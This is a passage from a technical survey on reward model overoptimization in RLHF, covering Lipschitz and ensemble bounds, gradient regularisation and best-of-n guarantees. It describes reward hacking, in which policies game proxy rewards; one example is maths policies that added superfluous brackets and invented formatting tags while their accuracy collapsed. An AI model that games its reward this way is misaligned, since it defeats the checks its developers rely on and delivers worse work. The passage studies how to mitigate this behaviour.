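If the "Certainly" replies are 0.01 away from the replies they replaced and the Lipschitz constants sum to 2, the gap is at most 0.02, regardless of the KL divergence. If every pair of different responses is one unit apart, W₁ equals the total variation distance. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses the same inequality for an agent that plans with an imperfect model of its environment. It calls the Lipschitz condition indispensable because a small distance does not limit how much a discontinuous function can change.

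This bound limits how far training can lower the true reward, but it can never guarantee that the true reward has improved. The proxy reward is itself Lipschitz, so the proxy gain cannot exceed L_r · W₁, and the bound on the gap is always at least that large. Subtracting the bound from the proxy gain therefore never gives a positive number. On the line above, at λ = 0.5, the proxy gain is 0.58 and the bound is 1.15, while the actual gap is 0.25. To guarantee an improvement, a developer would need a Lipschitz constant for the error itself that is smaller than the sum, or measurements of the error near the responses that the policy now writes.

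### Adding measured error

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, use such measurements to compare reward functions without training a policy on each. They measure the difference on a fixed distribution of situations, called the coverage distribution. When the number of situations is finite, their guarantee relies on a cap on the probability ratio, like the cap B on how much more probable training may make any response.

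In continuous spaces that cap can fail completely. The optimal policy may visit only a set of points that has probability zero under the coverage distribution. The reward there could take any value without changing the average error. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both rewards are Lipschitz. They then relax the Wasserstein distance: each response from the new policy still needs a partner from the coverage distribution, but a partner may serve up to α times its own probability. With W_α for the smallest average distance under this rule, and ν for the coverage distribution,

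E_π|e| ≤ α · E_ν|e| + (L_r + L*) · W_α(π, ν)

At α = 1, W_α is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. If α is at least the largest probability ratio, every response can be its own partner, so W_α is zero and the bound is α times the mean absolute error on the data. Values in between can give a much tighter bound than either extreme. Suppose that the policy gives half its probability to a response that never occurs in the labelled data, and that a paraphrase 0.05 away makes up a quarter of the data. Under each distribution, the remaining probability is on a single other response, one unit from both. The Lipschitz constants sum to 3 and the mean absolute error on the data is 0.05. The probability ratio is unbounded, and α = 1 gives a bound of 0.84. With α = 2, the paraphrase can partner all of the new response's probability, and the bound falls to 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.175.

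To bound regret, Gleave and colleagues apply this inequality to the policies optimal for the true reward and for the learned reward, then add the results. The distance term stays positive even if the measured error is zero, but they prove that regret still vanishes with the error when the coverage distribution has at least some minimum positive density everywhere. This is because a Lipschitz error that is large at one response must also be large at nearby responses. If |e| equals h at one response and e has Lipschitz constant L, then |e| is at least h/2 at every response within a distance of h/(2L), so the mean absolute error is at least h/2 times the probability of that neighbourhood. With h = 2 and L = 3, a neighbourhood that holds 5 per cent of the data would contribute at least 0.05 to the mean, so a measured error below 0.05 would rule out an error of 2 at that response.

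A Lipschitz assumption answers part of the negative result of Fluri and colleagues, in which a reward model overrates harmful answers written with cat emojis between the words. With the assumption, a guarantee depends on the probability of a neighbourhood of responses rather than of each exact response. If the distance ignores what separates the words, an emoji answer has the same neighbours as its plain version. Labels on ordinary harmful answers would then limit the error on the emoji versions too.

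### Distances between texts

The Lipschitz assumption is at least easy to state for images, because they are vectors of numbers and Euclidean distance can be used to compare them. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) studies models that turn noise into an image in many small steps. It bounds the difference in reward between random and deterministic sampling by the reward's Lipschitz constant times a Wasserstein distance between the two output distributions.

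Text has no such obvious distance. One option is the number of edited words, but a single edit can reverse the quality of an answer. Removing "not" from "Do not take this with alcohol" makes the advice dangerous, as does changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. If a single edit can change the error by its full range M, the error's Lipschitz constant is at least M. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so W₁ is at least the total variation distance, and the Wasserstein bound is no better than the range bound M · TV.

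Measuring distance by meaning makes L_r easy to compute, but L* can still be very large. A typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, its internal summary of the text. If developers measure distance between those hidden vectors, L_r is exactly the length of the weight vector. But suppose the network gives the 5 mg and 50 mg answers almost the same hidden vector. The proxy then scores them almost equally, while the true reward drops sharply over a tiny distance, so L* is enormous. For the true reward to be smooth, the distance must already separate good answers from bad ones, which is what the reward model was supposed to learn.

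Developers also cannot determine L* from their labels. If annotators prefer one of two answers 95 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a true difference of 2.9 points. If the answers are 0.1 apart, L* is at least 29. Labelling more pairs can only raise this minimum, whereas the bound requires a maximum over all pairs, including unlabelled ones. Wahi states more generally that any non-decreasing function of distance that lies above the gap will serve as an error envelope, but that finding one for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem. The Wasserstein bound is the case where the envelope is a straight line.

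Accounting for similarity between tokens can still improve training without providing a guarantee. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty, which is smaller when a token (a word or part of a word) is swapped for a similar one. On summarisation and dialogue, this penalty achieved higher win rates than KL and related penalties. These results support it as a training method, but they do not estimate L* or test the bound on the gap.

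### True reward as a function of the reward model

Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid distances between texts by changing the reward model and following the effect on the policy. They start from their covariance identity for the KL-penalised solution, which also holds when the reward used for evaluation, r′, differs from the optimised reward r:

E_π[r′] − E_ref[r′] = Cov_ref(r′, exp(r/λ)/Z)

To estimate the covariance, developers draw n of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, y₁, …, y_n, give response i the weight p_i = exp(r(y_i)/λ) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/λ), and subtract the plain average of r′ from the weighted one. The same weights give an estimate of the KL divergence, Σ p_i log(n p_i). (The paper's main definition swaps the two rewards in one term, but the proof in the appendix has them in the right places.)

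With r as the proxy and r′ as a trusted judgement of quality, the method predicts the true reward after optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using it to choose between reward models without training a policy on each. The prediction can be badly wrong when the sample misses a rare response. In the three-response example with λ = 0.25, a sample without C gives an estimated true reward of about 0.97, but the actual value is 0.41.

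The sample size also limits how much optimisation the method can describe, because the estimated divergence never exceeds log n, which is 4.6 nats for 100 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimated curves stopped early with 10 or 100 samples. With 10,000, the curve for their safety task ended at 9.14 nats, with a maximum proxy gain of 2.764. Best-of-n reached 2.722 and the best PPO run reached 2.084. The best run of direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a reward model, reached 1.690. Best-of-n and the estimated limit agree partly by construction, because at very small λ the estimate is close to the highest score among 10,000 samples, which is what best-of-10,000 returns. These are all proxy gains, since the experiments did not measure overoptimisation.

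### The exact loss from a wrong proxy

Now let π* be the policy that is optimal for the true reward and π_r the policy that is optimal for the proxy, both with the same λ. Since r = r* + e, the proxy's policy equals π* with each probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(e/λ). Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward in their Proposition 3. In a slightly shorter but equivalent form it is

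E_π*[r*] − E_π_r[r*] = −Cov_π*(r*, v), where v = exp(e/λ) / E_π*[exp(e/λ)]

The loss is positive when the proxy tends to overrate bad responses, but it can also be negative. If the proxy is exactly twice the true reward, optimising it at λ = 1 gives the same policy as optimising the true reward at λ = 0.5. In the example, this raises the true reward from 0.63 to 0.83.

The exponential dependence on the error and on 1/λ belongs to the factor exp(e/λ), which reweights the responses. The loss itself cannot grow exponentially for long if the true reward is bounded, because it can never exceed the distance between the best and the worst true reward. In the example that distance is 1:

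| λ | Factor exp(e/λ) for C | Actual loss of true reward | Range bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.11 | 1 | 580 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 0.56 | 2 | 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | 490 million | 0.998 | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The last column is their Proposition 4, which makes the attained true reward a Lipschitz function of the reward model. For two bounded reward models r and s,

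|E_π_r[r*] − E_π_s[r*]| ≤ C_λ · sd(r*) · √E_ref[(r − s)²]

where sd is the standard deviation under the reference policy and C_λ is at most exp(2m/λ)/λ, with m the largest absolute score that either model gives. With s = r*, the proposition bounds the loss from a wrong proxy. At λ = 1 the constant is e⁴ = 54.6, the standard deviation is 0.488 and the root-mean-square error is 0.2, so the bound is 5.3. The actual loss is 0.023, less than one two-hundredth of that.

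Much of the excess comes from m, which depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Subtracting 1 from every proxy and true reward changes neither policy, but it halves m and lowers the bound from 5.3 to 0.72. The proof uses exp(2m/λ) only as a ceiling on the probability ratios of the policies between π* and π_r. The largest such ratio in the example is 4.26, which gives a bound of 0.42. The appendix gives another ceiling, 1 divided by the smallest probability under the reference policy. At λ = 0.25, this reduces the bound from 3.5 million to 39, still far above the possible maximum of 1. It doesn't help for long texts, because any particular text has a tiny probability.

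### Small errors and the penalised objective

A sharper result comes from introducing the error gradually. Let r_t = r* + t · e, and let π_t be the optimal policy for r_t, so that t = 0 gives π* and t = 1 gives π_r. Differentiating the exact solution gives

d/dt E_π_t[r*] = Cov_π_t(r*, e)/λ

For a small error, the loss is therefore about −Cov_π*(r*, e)/λ. To first order, it depends on how the error varies with the true reward among the responses that the optimal policy generates. In the example at λ = 1, this estimate is 0.0076, a third of the actual loss, because C becomes more common as the error increases from zero to its full size, and the covariance grows in magnitude. If the reward model overrated C by only 0.2 points, the estimate would be 0.00076 and the actual loss 0.00084.

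Integrating the derivative from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the full loss, which leads to the range bound in the table. A quantity that lies in an interval of width M has a standard deviation of at most M/2 under any policy. If the error has range M and the true reward has range R, their covariance can't exceed RM/4, so the loss is at most RM/(4λ). The bound in Proposition 4 has an exponential because it measures the error as an average under the reference policy, where a large error on a rare response adds little to the average. The range bound has no exponential, but it requires the largest error over all responses, which sampling cannot establish.

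The true reward alone also leaves out the cost of divergence. Developers who maximise E_π[r*] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) care about the total. The exact solution implies that r* = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z*, where Z* is the sum that makes the probabilities of π* add up to one. Substituting this into the objective leaves λ log Z* − λ · KL(π ‖ π*), so the shortfall from using π_r in place of π* is exactly

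λ · KL(π_r ‖ π*)

In the example at λ = 1, the shortfall is 0.048. About half of it is lost true reward, and the rest is the extra penalty for moving further from the reference policy. Unlike the loss of true reward, the shortfall is never negative. Optimising the proxy that doubled every true reward raised true reward by 0.19 points but lowered the penalised objective by 0.09. For small errors the shortfall is about Var_π*(e)/(2λ), so halving every error cuts the shortfall to a quarter but only halves the loss of true reward.

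All of these results require some measure of the error's size, which preference data may leave unbounded. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a case where annotators compare step-by-step solutions only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. A reward model could then add any amount M to the reward of every step-by-step solution and subtract M from that of every direct answer without changing its training loss. The policy would favour the step-by-step solutions by an extra factor of exp(2M/λ). They conclude that annotators should also report how much better an answer is. Comparisons between the two groups would also address this failure, since under the Bradley-Terry model the size of the difference can be inferred from how often each answer is chosen. Smoothness would help too, if it held, because 2M could be at most (L_r + L*) · d when a step-by-step solution and a direct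 answer are a distance d apart.

### Gradient regularisation

Smoothness can also guide training when nobody knows the constants. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy in regions where the proxy reward has no sharp peaks. If the true reward changes slowly, a large jump in the proxy between two similar responses must be an error. Suppose that the proxy differs by more than K between responses at most δ apart, where K is greater than L* · δ. They prove that such pairs raise the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss above the loss of the true reward by at least

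2 · (σ(K) − σ(L*δ))² · P(such a pair)

where P is the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. If similar responses can differ by at most 0.5 in true reward but a tenth of all pairs are similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than 2, the excess loss is at least 0.013. The other half of the argument connects these jumps to training. If small changes to the policy's parameters barely reduce its average proxy reward, jumps of this type must be rare among its responses. Training can favour such flat maxima by subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty, Ackermann and colleagues compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny step along it and compute the gradient again. In one setting this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost next to the 7.4 seconds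 spent generating responses.

They first tested the idea indirectly, with a method that periodically resets the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. After each reset, the gradient norm rose and then fell. As it fell, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses also fell. Resets raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. Resets also helped in two of the three other cases, but made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

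Exact optimisation would not produce this benefit. Each cycle multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ), so i cycles lead to the same optimal policy as a single run with penalty weight λ/i. In the three-response example, four cycles at λ = 1 would lower the true reward from 0.61 to 0.41. Ackermann and colleagues found that a weaker KL penalty could not match the resets, which suggests that the gain comes from the path training takes.

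The explicit gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in each of these comparisons, all with Qwen 2.5 models:

| Training | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
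| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The instruction columns give win rates against reference answers on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday requests. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results, so it served as the true reward. The maths columns give the share of correct answers on grade-school problems after training on scores from a small language model that acted as judge. Without a penalty, the policies learned to raise their scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. In the smaller policy's run, the gradient norm rose as accuracy began to fall. The comparison with KL is less fair for maths than for instructions, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty for maths and reused settings from the preference experiments.

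The experiments are stronger than the theory. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and it needs a measure of distance between texts, which nobody has. It also assumes that the true reward is smooth, which is false for a maths problem with one correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient penalty could steer a policy towards proxy maxima that are flat but wrong, although they saw no case of this. For example, a reward model that gives a small bonus for every extra sentence would be smooth everywhere, so there would be no sharp peak for the penalty to steer the policy away from as its answers grew longer.

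## What averaging an ensemble removes and what disagreement cannot detect

Every bound so far takes the reward model's error as given. Averaging several reward models reduces part of that error, and the bounds then apply to what remains. How much remains depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated, which we can't determine from the models' scores alone.

### The limit of a large ensemble

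Suppose developers train J reward models by independent runs of the same procedure, for example with a new random seed each time, and optimise a policy against the mean of their scores. As J grows, the mean approaches the average model r̄, whose score for each response is the expected score over all possible runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, for bounded rewards, the true reward of the policy that is optimal for the ensemble mean converges to that of the policy that is optimal for r̄. The expected difference between these two true rewards shrinks at least as fast as 1/√J.

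On any one response, the members' deviations from r̄ are independent and average zero, so the products of different members' deviations also average zero. The ensemble mean's mean squared distance from r̄ is therefore 1/J times a single member's, and its square root falls as 1/√J. Proposition 4, the Lipschitz bound from the previous section, uses this distance to bound the difference in true reward. The published proof covers only the case where r̄ equals the true reward, but the same steps work for any r̄.

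The average model may itself be biased. Its error, r̄ − r*, is the shared error s, and a member's individual error is its deviation from r̄. The three-response example, where B is the good answer and C the useless one, shows both cases. Let λ = 0.25, let every member score A and B correctly, and let each member's score for C be one of two values with equal probability. The expected true reward is then:

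| Each member's score for C | One model | Five members | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or −2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 4 or 0 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

When the models score C at either 2 or −2, the average score is correct, and averaging five models recovers most of the loss. When they score it at either 4 or 0, the average is 2, as in the original example. A single model then has an even chance of scoring C correctly, but a large ensemble almost always overrates it, so averaging lowers the expected true reward.

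Which errors are shared depends on what changes between runs. If every run starts from the same pretrained model and uses the same comparisons, any flaw that comes from either is part of r̄. Varying the pretraining seed too, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, turns some of that shared error into individual error, which averaging can reduce. If annotators tend to prefer long answers, that bias stays in r̄ either way.

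Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but they offer the theorem as an explanation for why mistakes shared by an ensemble's members remained in the results of Eisenstein and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports an experiment that is also consistent with the theorem. The reward curve was smoother with an ensemble of judges than with a single judge, but accuracy still declined late in training.

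### Error variance and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab calculate how much error remains in an ensemble of finite size. Put all members' scores on a common scale and subtract each member's mean error on the prompt, so that every e_j averages zero over the responses that some fixed policy produces. Let V be the variance of each member's error and ρ the average correlation between two members' errors. The mean error is ē = (e₁ + … + e_J)/J. Squaring the sum gives J terms with expectation V and J(J − 1) terms with average expectation ρV. Dividing by J² gives

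Var(ē) = V · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With uncorrelated errors this is V/J. With any positive ρ it never falls below ρV, however many members the developers add.

Disagreement on a response is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean R:

D = (1/J) · Σ (r_j − R)²

Since every score contains the same true reward, the true reward cancels from r_j − R, and D is the spread of the errors alone. For any set of numbers, the average square equals the square of the average plus the spread, so (1/J) · Σ e_j² = ē² + D. Taking expectations gives V = Var(ē) + E[D], and therefore

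E[D] = V · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two formulas divide each member's error variance into a part that survives averaging and a part that appears as disagreement. For five members with V = 1:

| ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

At a fixed V, more disagreement means less error in the mean, although people usually take disagreement as a sign of more error. Disagreement works as a warning only if V differs between responses and the shared error tends to be large where the individual error is large. If the shared error s and the individual errors u are independent, Var(ē) = Var(s) + Var(u)/J and E[D] = Var(u)(J − 1)/J, so the expected disagreement does not depend on the variance of the shared error.

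Disagreement can also come from harmless differences in scale. If one of two members scores every response to a prompt 4 points higher than the other, D is 4 on every response even though the members rank them identically. Subtracting each member's average score on the prompt fixes this. A difference in units is worse because a penalty on disagreement could fall most heavily on the best responses. If one member's scores equal the true reward and another's are double, for example, D is a quarter of the squared true reward. Afrin and Shihab therefore fit each member's scale on separate calibration data.

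### Effective ensemble size

The effective size of an ensemble is the number of members with uncorrelated errors whose mean would have the same error variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use the same formula for samples in which people from one household or village give similar answers. At ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2. At ρ = 0.1, five members are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and the limit is 10. Lowering ρ therefore helps more than adding members, unless ρ is already low.

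When the members' variances differ, Afrin and Shihab define the effective size as the average member's error variance divided by the error variance of the mean. This ratio measures how much averaging improves on a typical member, so it can rise while the ensemble gets worse. Two members with independent errors of variance 1 have an effective size of 2, and their mean has an error variance of 0.5. Adding an independent third member with variance 10 raises the effective size to 3, but it also raises the error variance of the mean to 1.33. Weighting the members would help here, but the best weights depend on the covariance of the errors, which developers can't estimate without knowing the true reward.

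All these quantities also depend on which policy wrote the responses. A correlation measured on the reference policy's responses may underestimate the correlation on the optimised policy's responses if training has moved the policy towards flaws the members share.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can recover the shared error without further assumptions. The proof takes only a few steps:

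1. Each score is the true reward plus an error, r_j = r* + e_j.
2. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt.
3. Suppose that the true reward is really r* + h and that each member's error is e_j − h.
4. Each score is then (r* + h) + (e_j − h) = r_j, exactly as before.
5. The differences between members are also unchanged, but the mean error is now ē − h.

Since h is arbitrary, the same scores are compatible with any shared error. In the three-response example, suppose every member scores C at 2. C could be useless and overrated by all members, or it could be twice as good as B and scored correctly. Optimisation makes C the usual answer in both cases. Adding more members trained in the same way would not show which case is true.

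Correlations between scores do not help either, because members also agree when they are all correct. Take five members whose scores each have variance 2, with a covariance of 1.5 between any two, and suppose that the true reward is independent of the errors. All three of these explanations fit:

| Variance of true reward | Error variance of a member | ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
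|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

If everything is normally distributed, the scores have exactly the same distribution in all three cases. The ensemble could be nearly perfect or worthless.

Structural assumptions offer one way round the limit. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores of several language-model judges as the result of a hidden quality factor and hidden confounders, such as a taste for long answers. For continuous scores, it splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for the hidden factors. If the factors affect the judges in orthogonal patterns, the method can recover those patterns from the low-rank part. By default, it treats the factor with the strongest shared variation as quality, but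 it can use a small set of human ratings to identify quality instead. On 12 benchmarks, the method reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8 per cent.

The orthogonality assumption excludes the error that matters most here, one that all judges share. Such an error raises all the judges' scores equally, as quality does when they are well calibrated, so the two patterns are parallel and the method would merge them into one factor. The method can find a confounder that affects some judges more than others, but if most judges reward length more strongly than quality, its default rule would choose length.

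### Outside quality signals

The other way around the limit is to measure quality independently of the ensemble, using human ratings, an exact answer checker or a reward model kept out of training. This signal, a = r* + η, has its own error η, which averages zero and is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting a from member j's score therefore gives e_j − η instead of e_j. Because the same η enters every member's measured error, it looks exactly like shared error. It adds Var(η) to the apparent error variance of the ensemble mean and leaves disagreement unchanged.

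A second signal with its own independent noise removes this bias. Instead of squaring one measured error, the developer multiplies two:

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē)

The other three products average to zero because the two noises are independent of each other and of ē. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four members and ρ = 0.5, where the true value is 0.625. As the noise variance rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from one signal rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two signals stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

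Independence is the difficult condition to meet. Any noise the two signals share adds its variance to the estimate, and the estimate is too low if they share the ensemble's error. For example, if both signals are language models that overvalue length exactly as the ensemble does, subtracting either one removes the shared error from the measurement, and the developer finds only Var(u)/J. Afrin and Shihab recommend signals that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, and warn that models from different families may still have correlated errors.

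### Bounds for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling picks out large errors, so its result depends on the tail of the error distribution as well as its variance. Afrin and Shihab assume that the mean error ē on each of the n responses is sub-Gaussian, as defined earlier, with v in place of s²: E[exp(tē)] is at most exp(t²v/2) for every number t. If the errors are normally distributed, v can equal Var(ē), but if they include rare spikes, v may have to be much larger than Var(ē).

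Let z₁, …, z_n be the mean errors on the n responses. For any t > 0, exp(t · max z) is at most the sum of the n terms exp(t · z_i), and each of these has an expectation of at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[max z] ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2

The best choice, t = √(2 log n / v), turns the right-hand side into √(2v log n). The selected response cannot have a larger error than the maximum, so the expected overstatement, meaning the amount by which the ensemble overrates the selected response, satisfies

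overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

A constant offset on the prompt would add to the overstatement without affecting the choice.

Regret is the true reward of the best of the n responses minus that of the selected one. Let i be the selected response and k the best. The ensemble chose i, so r*_i + z_i ≥ r*_k + z_k, and therefore r*_k − r*_i ≤ z_i − z_k. The right-hand side is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and applying the same argument to both gives

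regret ≤ 2√(2v log n)

To get bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ, replace log n with log(n/δ) for the overstatement and log(2n/δ) for the regret.

The overstatement bound is close to the earlier KL bound, √(2s² KL), because the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is slightly below log n. For normal errors, v = V/J_eff, so an ensemble has the same bound at n^J_eff draws as a single model has at n. If a developer accepts the bound for a single model at n = 32, they can use about 320 draws with five members at ρ = 0.5, 1,024 with infinitely many members at the same correlation, and more than 33 million with five uncorrelated members.

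The argument does not require the responses to be independent. It also covers a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, as long as the next error still averages zero given everything seen so far and is sub-Gaussian with the same v. A search that has found a flaw breaks this condition, because the responses it tries next have errors that are positive on average. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not extend the guarantee to repeated training of a policy against the ensemble.

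The bounds held in simulations with normal errors, across 120 combinations of up to eight members, up to 32 responses and correlations from 0 to 0.9. The overstatement reached at most 56 per cent of its bound and the regret at most 12 per cent. The regret bound is loose because it allows for the selected response having the largest error and the best response having the smallest, which rarely happen together.

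### A certificate from measured errors

Developers do not know v, but they can estimate the variance of the mean error with two outside signals. In the certificate that Afrin and Shihab propose, the developer takes two responses to each of m prompts. For each signal, the developer subtracts it from the ensemble score and calculates how much the result differs between the two responses. The differences Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two signals no longer contain the prompt's offset, and the average of Δ₁Δ₂/2 estimates the variance. An allowance for sampling error turns this estimate into an upper limit v_U:

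v_U = estimate + C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ′)/(2m))

Here C₁ and C₂ are the largest possible sizes of the two differences, and the limit fails with probability at most δ′. Variance alone does not make an error sub-Gaussian, so the certificate also uses a known maximum error c. Bernstein's inequality then bounds the selected response's error, except with a further probability of δ, by

√(2 v_U log(n/δ)) + (c/3) · log(n/δ)

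In the one real application, which used 80 pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, the allowance was 0.61 and the typical variance estimate was 0.017. Every resulting limit was as large as the scoring range. Afrin and Shihab calculate that about 100,000 pairs would reduce the allowance to the size of the variance.

More pairs would not be enough for a search over 32 responses, because the second term of the bound alone is 4.8 with the maximum error of 2 and δ = 0.025 that they used. A tighter inequality would not be enough either. A variance of 0.017 is compatible with an error of about 2 on 0.4 per cent of responses, and 32 draws would include at least one such response with probability 0.13, so no certificate based only on variance and range can rule out that case at a failure rate of 0.025.

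### A Gaussian example

Normal distributions allow an exact answer in place of a bound. Suppose that the true reward of the reference policy's responses is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the ensemble's mean error is normal, independent of the true reward and has variance v. The ensemble score R = r* + ē then has variance 1 + v. Among responses with the same score, the average true reward is

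E[r* | R] = R/(1 + v)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives this formula in a more general form. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest ensemble score among n responses averages √(1 + v) · m_n, so the selected response has an average true reward of m_n/√(1 + v). Selecting by the true reward itself would give m_n. The ensemble therefore achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + v) of that gain, whatever n is.

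With V = 1 and n = 32, m_n is 2.07 and the results are:

| Ensemble | v | Fraction of possible gain | Proxy reward | True reward | Overstatement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0.71 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 2.63 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 2.62 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 2.04 |
| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 2.53 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 1.86 |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 2.27 | 1.89 | 0.38 | 1.18 |

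At ρ = 0.5, the first four extra members raise the fraction by 0.08, and all further members add only 0.03 in total. Five uncorrelated members do better than any number of members with this correlation. Going from one model to five at the same correlation cuts the overstatement by a third but raises the true reward by only 12 per cent.

The fraction is the same for a KL-penalised policy. Multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(R/λ) raises the mean true reward by 1/λ and the mean error by v/λ, at a divergence of (1 + v)/(2λ²) nats. So at a given divergence, the true reward is √(2 KL/(1 + v)), compared with √(2 KL) for a perfect reward model. At a given λ, the error moves the policy further from the reference policy without changing the mean true reward.

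The three explanations in the earlier table fit the same scores equally well but differ in how much the policy gains. It attains 0.97 of the possible gain under the first and 0.79 under the second. Under the third, all responses are equally good, so there is nothing to gain.

### When the true reward falls

In the Gaussian example, the error reduces the gain in true reward but never reverses it, so the true reward keeps rising as n grows or λ falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes the same observation and concludes that the decline in its experiments must have another cause.

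A correlation between error and true reward does not produce the usual pattern either, as long as the two are jointly normal. If their covariance is k, then

E[r* | R] = R · (1 + k)/(1 + v + 2k)

The slope is the same at every score, so the true reward either always rises or always falls as the score increases. It falls only if k is below −1, which requires v to exceed 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives the corresponding general result that the true reward grows without limit whenever its variance exceeds the error's.

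A rise followed by a fall requires a different distribution. Keep the true reward normal with variance 1 and independent of the error, but let the error have any distribution. Moving to a slightly higher score R reweights the possible errors exponentially, much as optimisation reweights responses, so the mean error at that score grows at a rate equal to its variance. Since r* = R − ē,

slope of E[r* | R] = 1 − Var(ē | R)

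The true reward falls as the score rises only where Var(ē | R), the variance of the error at a given score, exceeds 1. This happens when good responses and badly overrated ones receive the same score. It cannot happen if the error is normal with variance v, because the variance at a given score is then v/(1 + v), which is always below 1. It also cannot happen if the error lies in an interval of width 2 or less, because its variance is then at most 1.

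Suppose all five members overrate the same 0.1% of responses by 10 points and make no other errors, so their disagreement is always zero. Best-of-n then attains a true reward of about 2.3 at n = 150 but only 0.9 at n = 3,000, where the draws almost always include an overrated response. The true reward later recovers, because a very large sample contains many overrated responses and the best of them is good, but it doesn't return to 2.3 until n is roughly 60,000.

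If each member instead overrates a different one in a thousand responses, averaging reduces each overestimate from 10 points to 2. The true reward then never falls, and at n = 3,000 it is about 2.7.

Kwa and colleagues consider responses that score above a threshold, with an error that is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these responses returns to the average for all responses, because a very high score is much more likely to come from a very large error than from high quality. Averaging an ensemble makes such errors rarer but does not change this limit. If each member's error exceeds a large t with probability t⁻³ and the errors are independent, the mean of five errors exceeds t about one twenty-fifth as often as a single error does, but its tail still falls as t⁻³.

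The error can also grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers this the main cause of the decline it measured. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers that are too long. Five reward models trained on those comparisons could all learn the same rule, and they would then agree in overrating the long answers.

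## Penalising uncertain rewards: guarantees and their conditions

Averaging an ensemble's scores doesn't remove the error its members share. Pessimism is meant to steer the policy away from errors rather than remove them. Developers lower each response's proxy reward by an allowance for how wrong the score might be, then train the policy on the lowered score, called the pessimistic reward. If the allowance is large enough, the policy does almost as well as any policy whose responses the reward model scores reliably. However, it is difficult to find such an allowance without knowing the true reward.

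### The basic guarantee

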